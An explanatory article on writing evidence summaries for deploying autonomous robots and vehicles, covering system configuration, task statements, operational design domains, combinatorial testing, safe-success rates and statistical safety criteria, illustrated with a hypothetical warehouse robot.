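# Evidence summaries for deploying autonomous systems: supported tasks, operating conditions, established criteria, and when to restrict or revalidate

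## What is an evidence summary, and what decision does it serve?

An evidence summary is a short final statement of the conclusions that testing and analysis support about an autonomous system. An autonomous system is a machine, such as a robot or driverless vehicle, that senses its surroundings and chooses actions without a person commanding each one. Before the system goes into service, someone such as a warehouse operator, transport regulator or military commander has to read the summary and decide whether the system, as configured, may do a specific job in a specific place.

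Changing any part of the question can change the answer. Suppose a hypothetical warehouse robot, a single arm on a wheeled base, moves sealed cartons of up to 10 kg from shelves to a conveyor. It works at one site with trained staff nearby and makes about 5,000 picks a day. If the operator fits a different gripper, the tests on the old one may no longer apply. Asking the robot to lift open crates changes the task, and moving it to a second building with a sloping floor changes the operating conditions. The number of picks also matters, because at 5,000 a day, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 picks will occur about every other day. A demonstration of a hundred clean picks is very weak evidence that such a fault is absent.

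### Why a score or a full safety case falls short

A benchmark score is the result a system earns on a standard set of tasks. The warehouse operator can conclude little more from a high score than that the robot is promising. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a July survey of research on robots and other machines that act in the physical world, points out that existing benchmarks often record only task completion or total reward. On such a measure, a robot that swings a carton past someone's head on the way to the conveyor scores the same as one that waits for the person to move. Averages also hide rare, severe failures. Scores are also specific to the set-up in which they were measured. The survey lists firmware, control settings, camera placement, tools, payloads and the procedures people follow around the robot among the things that can materially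 change a result.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. It covers the right subject but can be very long. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), guidance for UK Ministry of Defence equipment projects, says a case may take a few pages for relatively low-risk equipment, or grow to the extensive documentation that a nuclear licence requires. For driverless vehicles, HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a study that the UK Department for Transport commissioned from the engineering company, warned that regulators might find the full case impractical to scrutinise. It proposed that manufacturers and operators submit a safety case report with the pertinent facts, while the regulator keeps the right to demand the rest.

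A short summary is also useful for approval. According to ASEMS, the responsible person signs a report that summarises the evidence at a particular time, because nobody can approve the body of evidence itself. That person needs a concise account of how strong and complete the arguments are, whereas a regulator needs far more technical detail, with references to the underlying documents.

The summary is the part of the safety case that the decision-maker reads and signs. It does not replace the full case, and each line in it should be traceable to the evidence. Its writers can still mislead the decision-maker by leaving out weak evidence, just as they could by burying it in a longer document.

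### The five statements

Yang and colleagues propose that an evaluation should end in five statements:

1. what the configured system can do, as far as the evidence supports it;
2. the tasks and operating conditions for which that holds;
3. the capability and safety criteria that the evaluators have shown it to meet;
4. the evidence behind the claim, and the assumptions it needs;
5. the changes or observations that call for restriction or revalidation.

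Such a list expresses a *bounded claim*, which is a claim about one configured system, for stated tasks and conditions, based on stated evidence. The *configuration* is the exact combination of hardware, software and model versions, tools, settings and supervision that the evaluators examined. It includes supervision because trials that a robot passed with a trained person a few steps away don't show that it can pass them alone. The operating conditions correspond to what engineers of driverless vehicles call the operational design domain, the conditions under which the designers intend an automated system to operate.

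An *assumption* is a premise of the argument that may become false in service. Suppose every trial of the warehouse robot used sealed cartons. If a supplier starts sending open trays, the trials no longer represent the robot's work, even though nothing in the robot has broken. *Revalidation* is renewed testing or analysis that re-establishes a claim after such a change or an adverse observation. In a *restriction*, the operator narrows the permitted tasks, places, speeds, conditions or autonomy while the claim is in doubt.

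The list of five statements is a research proposal, not a standard. It comes from a survey by researchers at the company Xspark AI and at universities in mainland China and Hong Kong. The survey describes itself as a structured synthesis of selected literature rather than a complete systematic review. It recommends the five statements but does not report a trial in which decision-makers used them and made better choices. It leaves thresholds to the standards for each field of use. The survey also grades claims on a scale from T0 to T5, which it states is not a certification scheme.

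In one of their examples, which is similar to the robot described above, a warehouse robot at level T3 performs specified pick-and-place tasks within validated workspaces, payloads and object classes. The claim does not automatically extend to new tools, new kinds of physical contact, public places or untested objects.

### Precedents in safety reports and licences

The better argument for the list is that people who approve dangerous equipment already ask for most of it. Under ASEMS, a safety case report typically includes a brief description of the system and the assumptions behind the case, such as staff numbers, training levels and the operating environment. It also gives the main safety requirements, the argument and evidence that the system meets them, and any counter-evidence that might invalidate the case. For the operator, it describes the operating envelope and any limits on use.

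The same guidance lists changes that should prompt a revision, including modifications, new activities, a different environment or role, and information from accidents or inspections. But the list is elsewhere in the procedure, outside the report template. Yang and colleagues make a modest but useful addition by putting the triggers next to the claim, where the person running the system is more likely to see them. ASEMS shows why this matters, since projects that go ahead with limits on use are asked how the people who need to know will learn of the limits and how anyone will enforce them.

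To account for location, HORIBA MIRA proposes splitting approval in two. Vehicle type approval would assess whether the vehicle is fit for the roads in a defined operating environment, while deployment approval would assess whether the operator's training, maintenance and incident procedures will preserve safety in a named place. Under this proposal, a developer who had tested only in Greenwich and Coventry could not win approval for a route in Milton Keynes.

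One US precedent, modelled on the driving licence, is *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016), written for the Air Force Research Laboratory at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation. An autonomous system can meet too many situations to test them all, and a system that learns may behave differently after testing ends. The paper therefore proposes that an authority license a particular system for specified missions and environments, under a specified plan for how people will use it. A licence for one mission would not cover another, just as a car licence does not cover buses. The licence records that there is enough assurance for the purpose at hand, not proof beyond all doubt.

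Their example is a reconnaissance drone that plans its own flight paths. Strong wind pushes it off course and makes its estimates of its own speed less accurate, which causes trouble near trees, buildings and utility poles. The first licence would therefore cover light winds over flat terrain. Later ones would allow either heavier winds or obstructed terrain, but not both, and a general licence would come last. If the first licence is broad enough to be useful, the drone can enter service under it, and its flight records become evidence for a wider licence. Monitoring might also reveal a growing mismatch between the drone's decisions and the standard of desired behaviour, and so trigger a "recall" of the unit. Upgrades would require new tests and a new licence.

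The analogy with drivers holds only partly, because an examiner can assume much less about a robot than about a person. An examiner can pass a driver after one short test because people share many skills that nobody needs to check, and the driver keeps the same licence after buying another car. Yang and colleagues warn that validating a robot with one gripper, payload, controller or workspace does not support deploying it after any of these changes. A robot's licence would therefore have to apply to a specific configuration rather than to a model name.

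Tate and colleagues' paper is a proposal, not the official position of the Defense Department. They judged the testing methods of 2016 insufficient for fielding systems that learn, and wrote in a companion volume that most such systems would need continuous certification. Part of the obstacle was organisational. A later summary from the Institute for Defense Analyses described defence safety bodies as certifiers whose work was poorly integrated with development and other testing. Official guidance does now include the idea of repeated evaluation. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), on developmental test and evaluation, calls for iterative approaches as the capabilities of these systems grow.

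### From validation to revalidation

A signature on the summary settles the matter only for as long as the claim holds. Yang and colleagues stress that a claim can lapse without an obvious failure. A *lapse* is the point at which a claim is no longer justified, whether or not anything has gone wrong. To notice one, the operator needs *runtime monitoring*, which means checking in service, by sensors, software or records, whether the claims and assumptions still hold. The survey arranges the work as a loop:

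validate → deploy → monitor → diagnose → restrict or update → revalidate

Suppose trials show that the warehouse robot handles the site's cartons well enough, and the operator puts it to work. Some weeks later, records show that it needs more attempts to grip cartons, although it hasn't dropped any. Staff find that a supplier has switched to a glossier carton, which the gripper holds less firmly. The claim never covered that surface, so it no longer applies to these cartons, even though there has been no injury or damage. The operator gives the glossy cartons back to human pickers and keeps the robot working on the others while engineers test its grip on the new surface. If the results are good, the robot can handle the glossy cartons again. If they are poor, the restriction stays or someone changes the gripper, which raises further questions about what to retest.

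Nobody in this story repeated the whole test programme. The loop that Yang and colleagues describe connects each change or incident to the particular claims, assumptions and tests it affects, and does not require complete recertification after every observation. This is a large part of why the five statements are kept separate. With only a verdict of "safe", the operator could not tell which part of the work was in doubt, and could only leave the robot running or switch it off.

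The steps can also take very different amounts of time. HORIBA MIRA expected that a regulator might need to restrict a vehicle as soon as possible after a serious event, for example by keeping it off routes with level crossings or off the road after dusk. Designing, making and assessing the engineering change might then take several months. A restriction that lasts that long has to be acceptable to the operator, which is a reason to work out the options before the machine enters service.

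### A first summary for the warehouse robot

A vendor might describe the robot as "safe for warehouse use", but this phrase gives almost no information because warehouses differ in their floors, loads, traffic and people. Yang and colleagues reject similar labels, such as "indoor operation", because they omit variables that directly affect capability and risk. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, UK guidance for military aircraft, cites safety researcher Tim Kelly's stronger view that nobody can argue for safety without considering the context of use.

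A first attempt at something better takes five lines:

| Statement | First entry for the warehouse robot |
|---|---|
| Supported work | This base, arm and gripper, with the software and model versions on record, can move sealed cartons within the weight limit from shelf to conveyor. |
| Tasks and conditions | Ordinary picking at this one site, in the aisles where the trials took place, with trained staff nearby. |
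| Criteria met | Enough completed picks, and few enough drops and contacts with people, against levels fixed before the trials. |
| Evidence and assumptions | Trials at the site and analysis of the robot's speed and force limits, assuming that cartons arrive sealed and that everyone nearby has had the training. |
| Restriction or revalidation | A new gripper, software version, carton type or shelf layout; a rise in drops, failed grips or near misses. |

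Even without numbers, the table is enough to rule out some requests. Suppose a shift manager wants the robot to unload open crates on a Saturday, when untrained temporary workers will be on the floor. The operator can refuse because open crates are outside the supported work and untrained workers are outside the operating conditions. A summary that said only "safe for warehouse use" would have permitted it. The operator cannot yet approve the ordinary weekday job, though, because the summary is still an outline, with no values for "enough" and "few enough".

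## Which tasks and operating conditions should the summary name?

The warehouse robot's summary begins with "this base, arm and gripper". Anyone who later checks the deployed robot against the claim needs to know which base, arm and gripper the evaluators tested, on what tasks and in what surroundings. The summary has to give these details before the numbers, because a success rate means little without them.

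### The configuration

Evaluators can test a single part, such as the software that locates cartons in camera images. They can also test the complete robot, or the robot together with the people who work around it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* cautions that evidence about one of these does not automatically support a claim about another. For example, the carton-finding software might report its own uncertainty accurately while the arm stops too late. Because the decision is whether to deploy the whole robot, the claim has to cover the whole robot as installed, including its supervision.

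A record that identifies the configuration would give at least:

- the base, arm, gripper and any other tools, by model and serial number;
- the sensors, with their positions and settings;
- the version of the trained model, the firmware (the software built into motors and sensors) and the controller's settings;
- the payload and the network connection;
- the supervision, meaning who stands by, with what training and what power to stop the robot.

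Evidence seldom carries over from one configuration to another because much of a robot's skill depends on its body. With a different arm, the model may still recognise a carton, but the reach, grip, braking and safe force limits are different. A new controller can also move the arm a different distance in response to the same command.

Ordinary test scores can hide such differences. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used simulation to test vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It tested two versions of one model, OpenVLA-OFT. One used a fixed camera and a camera on the robot's wrist, while the other used only the fixed camera. They completed 97.1% and 95.3% of the standard tasks, respectively, which would look nearly equal to a buyer. When the researchers changed the fixed camera's viewpoint,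 the version with the wrist camera completed 59.7% and the other 16.8%.

*Colosseum V2* (Morgan et al., 2026) reports a similar gap between one-arm and two-arm robots. Randomising the starting poses reduced the π0.5 model's success rate by 12.9% on one-arm tasks and by 51.4% on two-arm tasks, relative to its normal level. The tasks and the control method also differed, so the result does not isolate the second arm as the cause. But an operator who buys a different robot usually changes several such things at once too.

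A list of conditions that are harmless for one model may not apply to another. Fei's group found that the models they tested in 2025 generally coped better with new lighting and backgrounds than with new camera positions. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports that a newer model, tested on the same benchmark, did worst with extreme lighting (53.5% success) and unfamiliar table textures (55.6%), both at the hardest level.

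### The task

A supported task needs an action, the objects of the action, its limits, the people or systems that may order it, and the exclusions. For the warehouse robot, it might read:

> The robot picks up one sealed, matt cardboard carton of up to 10 kg from a shelf and sets it on the conveyor when the order system or shift supervisor requests it. It may not handle open or damaged cartons, unload pallets, or pass a carton to a person.

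The last exclusion, handing a carton to someone, involves almost the same movement as the supported task. But it requires the arm to approach a person on purpose, which nobody has tested. The clause about who may give orders prevents a passer-by from creating a new task by asking for a carton.

Exclusions also show which work remains with people. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that delivers small packages around an office but may not load or unload them. A person has to do that safely, so the description should include the person's part. *CARVS* (2026), a paper on routing warehouse robots, describes a similar division of work in fulfilment centres. Current grippers cannot reliably handle every product, so people pick and pack the goods while mobile robots carry the totes. A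 summary that listed "order fulfilment" as a supported task would wrongly credit the robots with picking and packing.

The "indications for use" of a medical device are a mature version of the task statement. In the United States, they describe the disease or condition the device will diagnose, treat, prevent, cure or mitigate, and the patients it is for. The regulator judges the evidence against them, so good results in adults do not entitle the manufacturer to sell the device for newborns. But the indications mainly restrict the manufacturer, since US doctors may generally use a device outside them on their own professional judgement. A shift manager has no comparable training or licence, so a robot's task statement has to bind the operator as well as the vendor.

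*CRAB-H* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal for care robots, takes the same approach further. It suggests writing down a task's requirements before considering any particular robot. Its worked example is moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair. The example covers patients of 40 to 120 kg who can communicate consent, on an indoor floor that isn't slippery, with the wheelchair within 1.5 m and a clear radius of at least 1.8 m. It excludes hoist transfers and patients with unstable vital signs or an active pain episode. A qualified care worker must be present throughout. The example also sets the required capabilities, such as detecting an imbalance of more than 8° and starting to support the patient within 150 milliseconds.

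Eide and Holt call the comparison between the robot and the task the "capability margin". Despite the name, the main test involves no subtraction. If *C* is the level that the robot has demonstrated and *R* is the level that the task requires, then certification needs

*C*ᵢ ≥ *R*ᵢ for every critical capability *i*

The levels come from a four-point scale on which 4 is better than 3, but not by any fixed amount. Adding up the differences would therefore have no clear meaning, and it would let excellent positioning make up for poor fall detection. In one example, an imaginary "System X" meets the requirements for force control, distress detection, positioning and consent, but it fails certification because it reaches only level 2 in fall detection, where the task requires level 4. If evaluators cannot agree closely enough on how to score a capability, CRAB-H removes it from the certificate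 and covers it with operating rules such as human supervision.

CRAB-H has had almost no testing. Eide and Holt did not evaluate any robots, and in their draft they call for a full study of whether different evaluators reach the same scores. They introduce one low figure for agreement between evaluators as a supposition, then later describe it as the result of a pilot study. The accident records they based their list of capabilities on are not public, and their company, Wybe Labs, develops governance tools for autonomous systems. The format of their wheelchair example is worth copying because a nurse could read it and see which patients it doesn't cover, but the example's thresholds need evidence before anyone relies on them.

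### The operational design domain

For the surroundings, engineers of driverless vehicles have the most developed vocabulary. In its standard ISO 34503, ISO (2023), the International Organization for Standardization, divides the operational design domain (ODD) into three groups of attributes:

- scenery, such as zones, road types, surfaces, signs and junctions;
- environmental conditions, which include weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity;
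- dynamic elements, meaning the other traffic and the vehicle itself.

The first edition of ISO 34503, from August 2023, is still current. It grew partly out of PAS 1883, a 2020 British specification that many documents still cite as the standard list of attributes. Those citations are out of date because BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) turned the specification into a guide to applying ISO 34503 and removed the parts that the international standard had replaced.

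A taxonomy of this kind lists conditions to mention, such as fog, but the writer still has to determine how much fog the vehicle can handle. ISO 34503 does not cover basic test procedures or monitoring of the attributes. Software can catch some omissions. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, turned the taxonomy into a machine-readable template. Some entries have no default value, so a writer has to specify whether traffic keeps to the left or the right. The template can also reject values outside a permitted range, such as an implausible lane width.

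The checklist also covers little of how people and traffic behave. WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (April 2026) proposed correcting draft United Nations guidance on the ground that an ODD does not define traffic behaviour. In the warehouse, "trained staff present" does not specify whether staff reach past the moving arm to take a carton. The writer has to state any such expectation separately, as an assumption.

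Deciding how finely to divide the conditions takes judgement. Hawkins's group give the example of a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, where "people" is too coarse a category because differences between children and adults affect safety. But each extra division multiplies the number of combinations, and too many make the analysis unmanageable. A reasonable rule is to split a category when the robot's performance or the possible harm differs within it. The colour of the warehouse staff's overalls would probably need an entry only if it affected how well the robot detects the staff.

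A road taxonomy is also incomplete for a robot that handles objects. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds tools, payloads, object classes, types of contact and distance to people. These conditions interact. For example, a loaded arm takes longer to stop than an empty one moving at the same speed, so the safe distance to a person depends on the payload. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), Rødseth and colleagues proposed an "operational envelope" for ships that includes the capabilities of the human operators and the fallbacks. A similar envelope would suit a warehouse, where the robot's safety depends partly on an attendant who can reach the stop button.

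### Listing what is allowed or what is forbidden

The summary also needs a rule for conditions it does not mention. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), a study of farm machinery, describes two modes in OpenODD, a format for describing operating domains. Restrictive mode excludes any unmentioned condition from the domain, while permissive mode includes it.

Skoglund's group, who use the restrictive mode, point out that templates and default values can provide much of the convenience of a permissive list. The two kinds of list can describe exactly the same conditions, but they differ when the writer forgets something. If nobody thought about smoke from a nearby fire, a permissive list allows the robot to work in it and a restrictive list does not. With a restrictive list, the operator will sometimes have to stop the robot because of a harmless change, such as a new brand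 of floor paint, until someone has checked it. For a first deployment, an unnecessary stop is usually the better mistake, since the claim should cover only what the evidence supports.

However, a vehicle may still encounter conditions that its ODD excludes. HORIBA MIRA therefore recommends that developers include any foreseeable situation that would demand immediate action from the vehicle, even if the vehicle has to slow down or keep a wider distance. In its example of a driverless vehicle on a university campus where people may ride e-scooters, the developer should include e-scooters in the ODD rather than exclude them to avoid testing. Heavy snow can stay outside the ODD, because the vehicle must detect it but does not need to take emergency action.

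The same reasoning applies to untrained visitors in the warehouse. The operator can forbid normal work while visitors are on the floor, but one may still walk through the wrong door. The trials therefore have to include a person who appears without warning and does not know the rules. Open crates are easier to exclude because the order system can block any order that would send the robot to one.

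### The site as it really is

The ODD describes the system, and it can be accurate even if no suitable site exists. ISO 34503 therefore defines a second term, the *target operational domain* (TOD), for the conditions in which people will expect the system to work. HORIBA MIRA, which calls it the target operating domain, wants it to specify the actual routes or areas, because a subtle local feature, such as an unusual junction or an object that blocks the line of sight, can significantly change a vehicle's behaviour.

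The evaluators have to check that the ODD covers everything in the description of the site, and that the description matches the site. The second check is easy to neglect. A description of the warehouse written from the floor plan would include the aisles and shelves, but would probably omit the low sun that comes through the loading door at seven in the morning and the wet tracks that forklifts leave on rainy days. To find these, someone has to watch the aisles through every shift, preferably in more than one season.

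If the site has conditions outside the ODD, the operator can change the site (for instance, by hanging a curtain over the loading door), restrict the robot to the hours and aisles that fall within the ODD, or do more testing. ISO accepts that no written ODD will cover everything that happens at a real site, so it requires designers to provide a fallback for when the vehicle leaves its ODD.

### Vague words and the wrong measurements

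A condition such as "light rain" can mean different things to different operators. In its reports for aviation, Australia's Bureau of Meteorology classes rain as light when less than 2.5 mm falls in an hour. iHydro Sarawak (2026), a Malaysian state government service, uses the term for 0.5 to 10 mm an hour. A vehicle with a permit for "light rain" could therefore drive in 6 mm an hour under the Sarawak definition, but not under the Australian one, which classes that rain as moderate. "Heavy carton", "good lighting" and "quiet aisle" are similarly ambiguous indoors. A number with a unit removes most of the ambiguity, provided that the summary also says where and how to take the measurement.

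The number also has to describe something that affects the machine. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (Cowling, 2026) reports a test in which four trained models controlled a small robot arm that had to put a green ball into a basket. The models succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts at about 520 lux, the standard unit for the light falling on a surface, and in 19 of 40 after the room was dimmed to about 45 lux. However, the front camera's images were on average only 3% darker and the wrist camera's 19% darker, most likely because automatic exposure made up for most of the lost light. The similar success rates therefore don't show that the models tolerate darkness.

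Cowling also found that the front camera's images differed more in colour from the training images in normal light than in dim light, even though the normal light matched the training sessions in lux. The study was small, used only one arm, and cannot rule out a fall of ten percentage points in success. Its recommendation to record the camera settings and compare the images with those from training is still sound, because the model's input is the image rather than the room itself. Evaluators should also check the settings occasionally, since some can reset silently when someone reconnects a camera.

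### Conditions that the system cannot sense

The robot cannot detect some conditions, even though they are precise and relevant. Hawkins's group mention translucent walls and doors, which some sensors, such as lidar (a laser rangefinder), cannot detect. They advise specifying the material, since an entry for "doors" would not show that the sensor might miss them. The warehouse robot also cannot detect whether the person beside it has had the safety training, and it cannot measure that a carton weighs 12 kg until it starts to lift.

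For each of these, somebody other than the robot has to take responsibility for the condition. The warehouse could cover its glass doors with opaque film, let staff into the aisles only with a badge that proves their training, and have the order system check each carton's recorded weight before sending a request. The summary should then name the badge gate or the weight record as part of the condition, because the claim depends on it. When nobody can sense or control a condition, the trials have to cover its whole plausible range, as the operator will never know which part of the range applies. (How to detect that a robot has left its permitted conditions is a problem for monitoring.)

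### Combinations that nobody has tested

A summary usually lists conditions one by one, and evaluators often test them that way. *Ego Guidance* (2026) describes trials on real robots with altered lighting, an unfamiliar tablecloth or distracting objects, with ten separate attempts per task for each condition. Such results don't show what happens when the lighting and the tablecloth change together. A single condition can also affect two tasks very differently. Under a dimmed white light and a flashing coloured one, the new model in that paper still succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts at moving a cucumber, the same as in normal light. At handing over a flower, it fell from 8 successes to 2, so a summary that said only "works under altered lighting" would be false for that task.

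Testing everything together quickly becomes impossible. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines the operational domain as the product of the sets of possible values,

OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

where each D holds the values of one attribute. With eight attributes of three values each, there are 3⁸, or 6,561, combinations.

Results for single conditions would be enough if their effects were independent. Suppose the warehouse robot succeeds in 96% of ordinary picks, 90% with heavy cartons and 80% from high shelves. Heavy cartons then keep 90/96 of its normal success and high shelves keep 80/96. If the two effects are independent, heavy cartons on high shelves should give

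96% × (90/96) × (80/96) = 75%

Fei and colleagues tested this kind of prediction in simulation on one model from 2025. They compared pairs of changes, including lighting, camera position, starting pose and sensor noise, over 2,000 repeated trials. The success rate under both changes together was consistently lower than this multiplication predicts, which they call a negative "compositionality gap". Because they tested only one model, and only in a simulator, the size of the effect may not carry over to a warehouse. The result is still a good reason not to treat 75% as a safe estimate. Assuming 80%, the lower of the two separate results, would be even less safe.

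Software testers partly solve this problem by covering every pair of values rather than every full combination. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example with four settings, two with three values each and two with two values each. Of the 36 possible combinations, 34 are valid, and nine well-chosen tests cover every valid pair. Evaluators can then report their *combinatorial coverage*, which *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines as the proportion of valid combinations of a given size that appear in the tests.

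*Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) cites studies in which testing combinations of two to four settings could find more than 90% of software failures, but notes that a fault may appear only when more settings are combined than the tests covered. A single attempt also shows very little about how reliably a robot performs. Cowling accidentally ran one model twice in similar light, ten minutes apart. It succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts both times, but the two runs gave the same outcome at only 6 of the 10 ball positions. Nine trials could therefore include every pair of conditions and still provide almost no information about how often the robot fails under each pair.

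The summary can deal with the rest by permitting only some combinations. HORIBA MIRA proposes a table showing which manoeuvres are permitted in which operating conditions, and which equipment must be free of faults for each combination. In bad weather, for example, a vehicle might continue at a lower speed and avoid part of its route. The reconnaissance drone's second licence was a simple version of such a table, allowing stronger wind or obstructed terrain but not both.

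### The warehouse robot's task and condition lines

With invented but plausible figures, the entries for the warehouse robot could look like this:

| Entry | What the summary states |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Base, arm and suction gripper by serial number; software, firmware and model versions; two cameras in recorded positions with fixed exposure; one trained attendant within 20 m who can stop the robot. |
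| Task | Move one sealed, matt cardboard carton of up to 10 kg, with sides of 20 to 50 cm, from shelf to conveyor, at the request of the order system or the shift supervisor. |
| Excluded tasks | Open or damaged cartons, other surfaces, pallets, and passing cartons to people. |
| Place | Aisles 1 to 6 of the named building, on a dry, level floor, with the loading-door curtain closed. |
| Light and network | 300 to 600 lux at the shelf, with image brightness inside the range recorded in the trials; site wireless network working. |
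| People | Staff with a training badge may enter the aisles. The arm moves only when nobody is within 1.5 m. Visitors may not enter, but the trials included people walking in unannounced. |
| Combinations | Cartons over 7 kg only from shelves below 1.2 m. |
| Anything not listed | Outside the claim. |

The table has a row on combinations because the trials covered heavy cartons on low shelves and lighter cartons on high ones, but never heavy cartons on high shelves. If the warehouse keeps much of its heavy stock on high shelves, this restriction will be expensive. The operator can move the stock, leave those cartons to human pickers or pay for the missing trials.

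## When has a capability or safety criterion been established?

The first draft of the warehouse robot's summary required "enough completed picks, and few enough drops and contacts with people". Evaluators have to replace those words with numbers before they can test the robot. An *acceptance criterion* is a measurable level of capability or safety that the evaluators fix in advance and that the system has to meet. The evidence establishes a criterion when a system that fell short of it would have been unlikely to produce the same results. A score that matches the criterion may not be enough. If the criterion is a 98% completion rate, for example, a robot with a true rate of 95% would still complete at least 98 of 100 picks about 12% of the time.

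Evaluators who set the pass level after the trials can pick one the robot has already met, or decide that a bump they saw was harmless. Industry practice is fairly loose. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of how several companies test driving systems, found no single rule for when testing was sufficient. Participants mentioned collision avoidance, success thresholds, scenario coverage, regulation and engineering judgement. Two also described waiting until enough driving data had accumulated and the vehicle still behaved as expected, though one of them stressed how hard it is to know how much road testing is enough.

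### Capability and safety together

Capability and safety need separate criteria because a robot can gain one by giving up the other. A robot that refuses every pick never hurts anyone, and a robot that never slows down for people finishes more picks. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* combines the two in its main measure, the *safe-success rate*:

safe-success rate = (trials completed with no unacceptable violation) ÷ (all evaluated trials)

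Every trial then has one of four outcomes:

| | No unacceptable violation | Unacceptable violation |
|---|---|---|
| **Task completed** | *Safe success*: the carton reaches the conveyor and nobody is at risk. | *Unsafe success*: the carton reaches the conveyor after the arm has swung past someone's head. |
| **Task not completed** | *Safe failure*: the gripper cannot hold the carton, so the robot leaves it on the shelf and calls the attendant. | *Unsafe failure*: the robot drops the carton beside someone in the aisle. |

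Checking only whether a system completed its task can miss unsafe behaviour. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot arm that has to put a coffee can on a plate while the can is holding up a bottle. If the arm takes the can straight away, the bottle falls, but an ordinary success check passes the trial because the can is on the plate. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) rescored existing simulated tasks for faults such as excessive contact and disturbing nearby objects. Fifteen models had average success rates above 90% on tabletop tasks, yet 18–28% of their episodes were unsafe. In *BeSafe-Bench* (2026), GPT-5 had the highest success rate on one set of robot tasks, but about 41% of its runs were both successful and unsafe.

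These figures depend on what the evaluators count as a violation and how long they watch. Luo's group counts a contact only if it exceeds 0.1 newtons and lasts several frames. In tasks where the danger lies in the final position, they keep the simulation running for five seconds after the robot finishes, in case an object rolls away or topples. For the warehouse robot, the unacceptable violations might be moving the arm while someone is within 1.5 m, touching a person, or letting a carton fall or sit unstably where it could hit someone. A carton that slips from the gripper back onto its shelf would be a safe failure.

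The safe-success rate cannot be the only criterion, because it does not distinguish between the other outcomes. A robot with 2,940 safe successes and 60 missed grips has the same 98% rate as one with 2,940 safe successes and 60 collisions. A low violation rate can also mislead because, as Luo and colleagues point out, a robot may achieve one by rarely acting or by failing before it reaches the dangerous part of the task. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), another robot benchmark, therefore reports all four outcomes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also recommends dividing safe failures into justified and unnecessary stops, and reporting the severity of violations and the worst outcome.

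### Setting the safety level

The simplest kind of safety criterion is an absolute target, such as at most one violation in 1,000 picks. Evaluators can test it directly, but somebody has to justify the number. One in 1,000 might be tolerable for a robot that makes ten picks a day and could at worst bruise a hand, but it would be far too high for a busy robot that could crush someone.

A comparison with a competent human gives the number a basis. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) writes the requirement as

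*k* × λ(system) < λ(human)

where λ is the average frequency of injuries and *k* is a safety factor. With *k* = 2, for example, the system's injury rate would have to be less than half the human rate. The condition must hold separately at each of several levels of injury, so fewer bruises cannot make up for more deaths. The framework leaves out collisions that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent. For a fair comparison, the human rate has to leave out the same kind of collision.

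The human figures used for comparison also have to come from work similar to the system's. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025), UN Regulation 157 and EU Regulation 2022/1426 both use human driving as the baseline, but only the EU regulation ties the criteria to the system's operational design domain (ODD). Similarly, a warehouse's injury records don't provide a comparable baseline for picking if they combine it with forklift driving and work on ladders. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends human performance standards as a baseline but warns that relevant standards may not exist and that some depend on expert interpretation.

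Requiring an autonomous system to match the average human is also a decision about when to deploy it. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), from the US research organisation RAND, described how driverless cars that enter service early might become as good as the average driver sooner and save more lives overall, but public anger after a crash could stop the industry.

A third approach is to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The operator keeps adding precautions until the next one would cost far more than its reduction in risk justifies. This includes inexpensive improvements that a fixed target would not require. If an inexpensive sensor at the aisle entrance would prevent some dangerous encounters, the operator should fit it even though the robot has already met its target. But the safest practicable robot may still be too dangerous to use, so this approach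 also needs an absolute limit. For the warehouse robot, it would be reasonable to set a fixed limit for the trials, check that limit against the record of human pickers, and still require the inexpensive precautions.

### What 3,000 trials without a violation show

Suppose the evaluators run 3,000 trials of the warehouse robot and record 2,940 safe successes, 60 safe failures and no unacceptable violations. The observed safe-success rate is 98%, and with 95% confidence the true rate is at least 97.5%. At 5,000 picks a day, a 2% failure rate would leave about 100 cartons for a person to move.

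The absence of violations does not show that the violation rate is zero. If each pick has probability *p* of a violation, and the picks are independent, the probability of *n* picks without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, which gives

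*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 3,000 trials, the bound is 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1% per pick. At 5,000 picks a day, that rate would mean five violations a day.

The true rate may be far lower than five violations a day, but the trials cannot distinguish a robot with one violation a year from one with several a day. If the operator will accept at most one a year, the limit is one in 1.825 million picks. The rule of three then requires about 5.5 million picks without a violation, which would take three years at the planned rate. In general, showing that a rare event happens at most once in a given period requires running the system for about three such periods without it.

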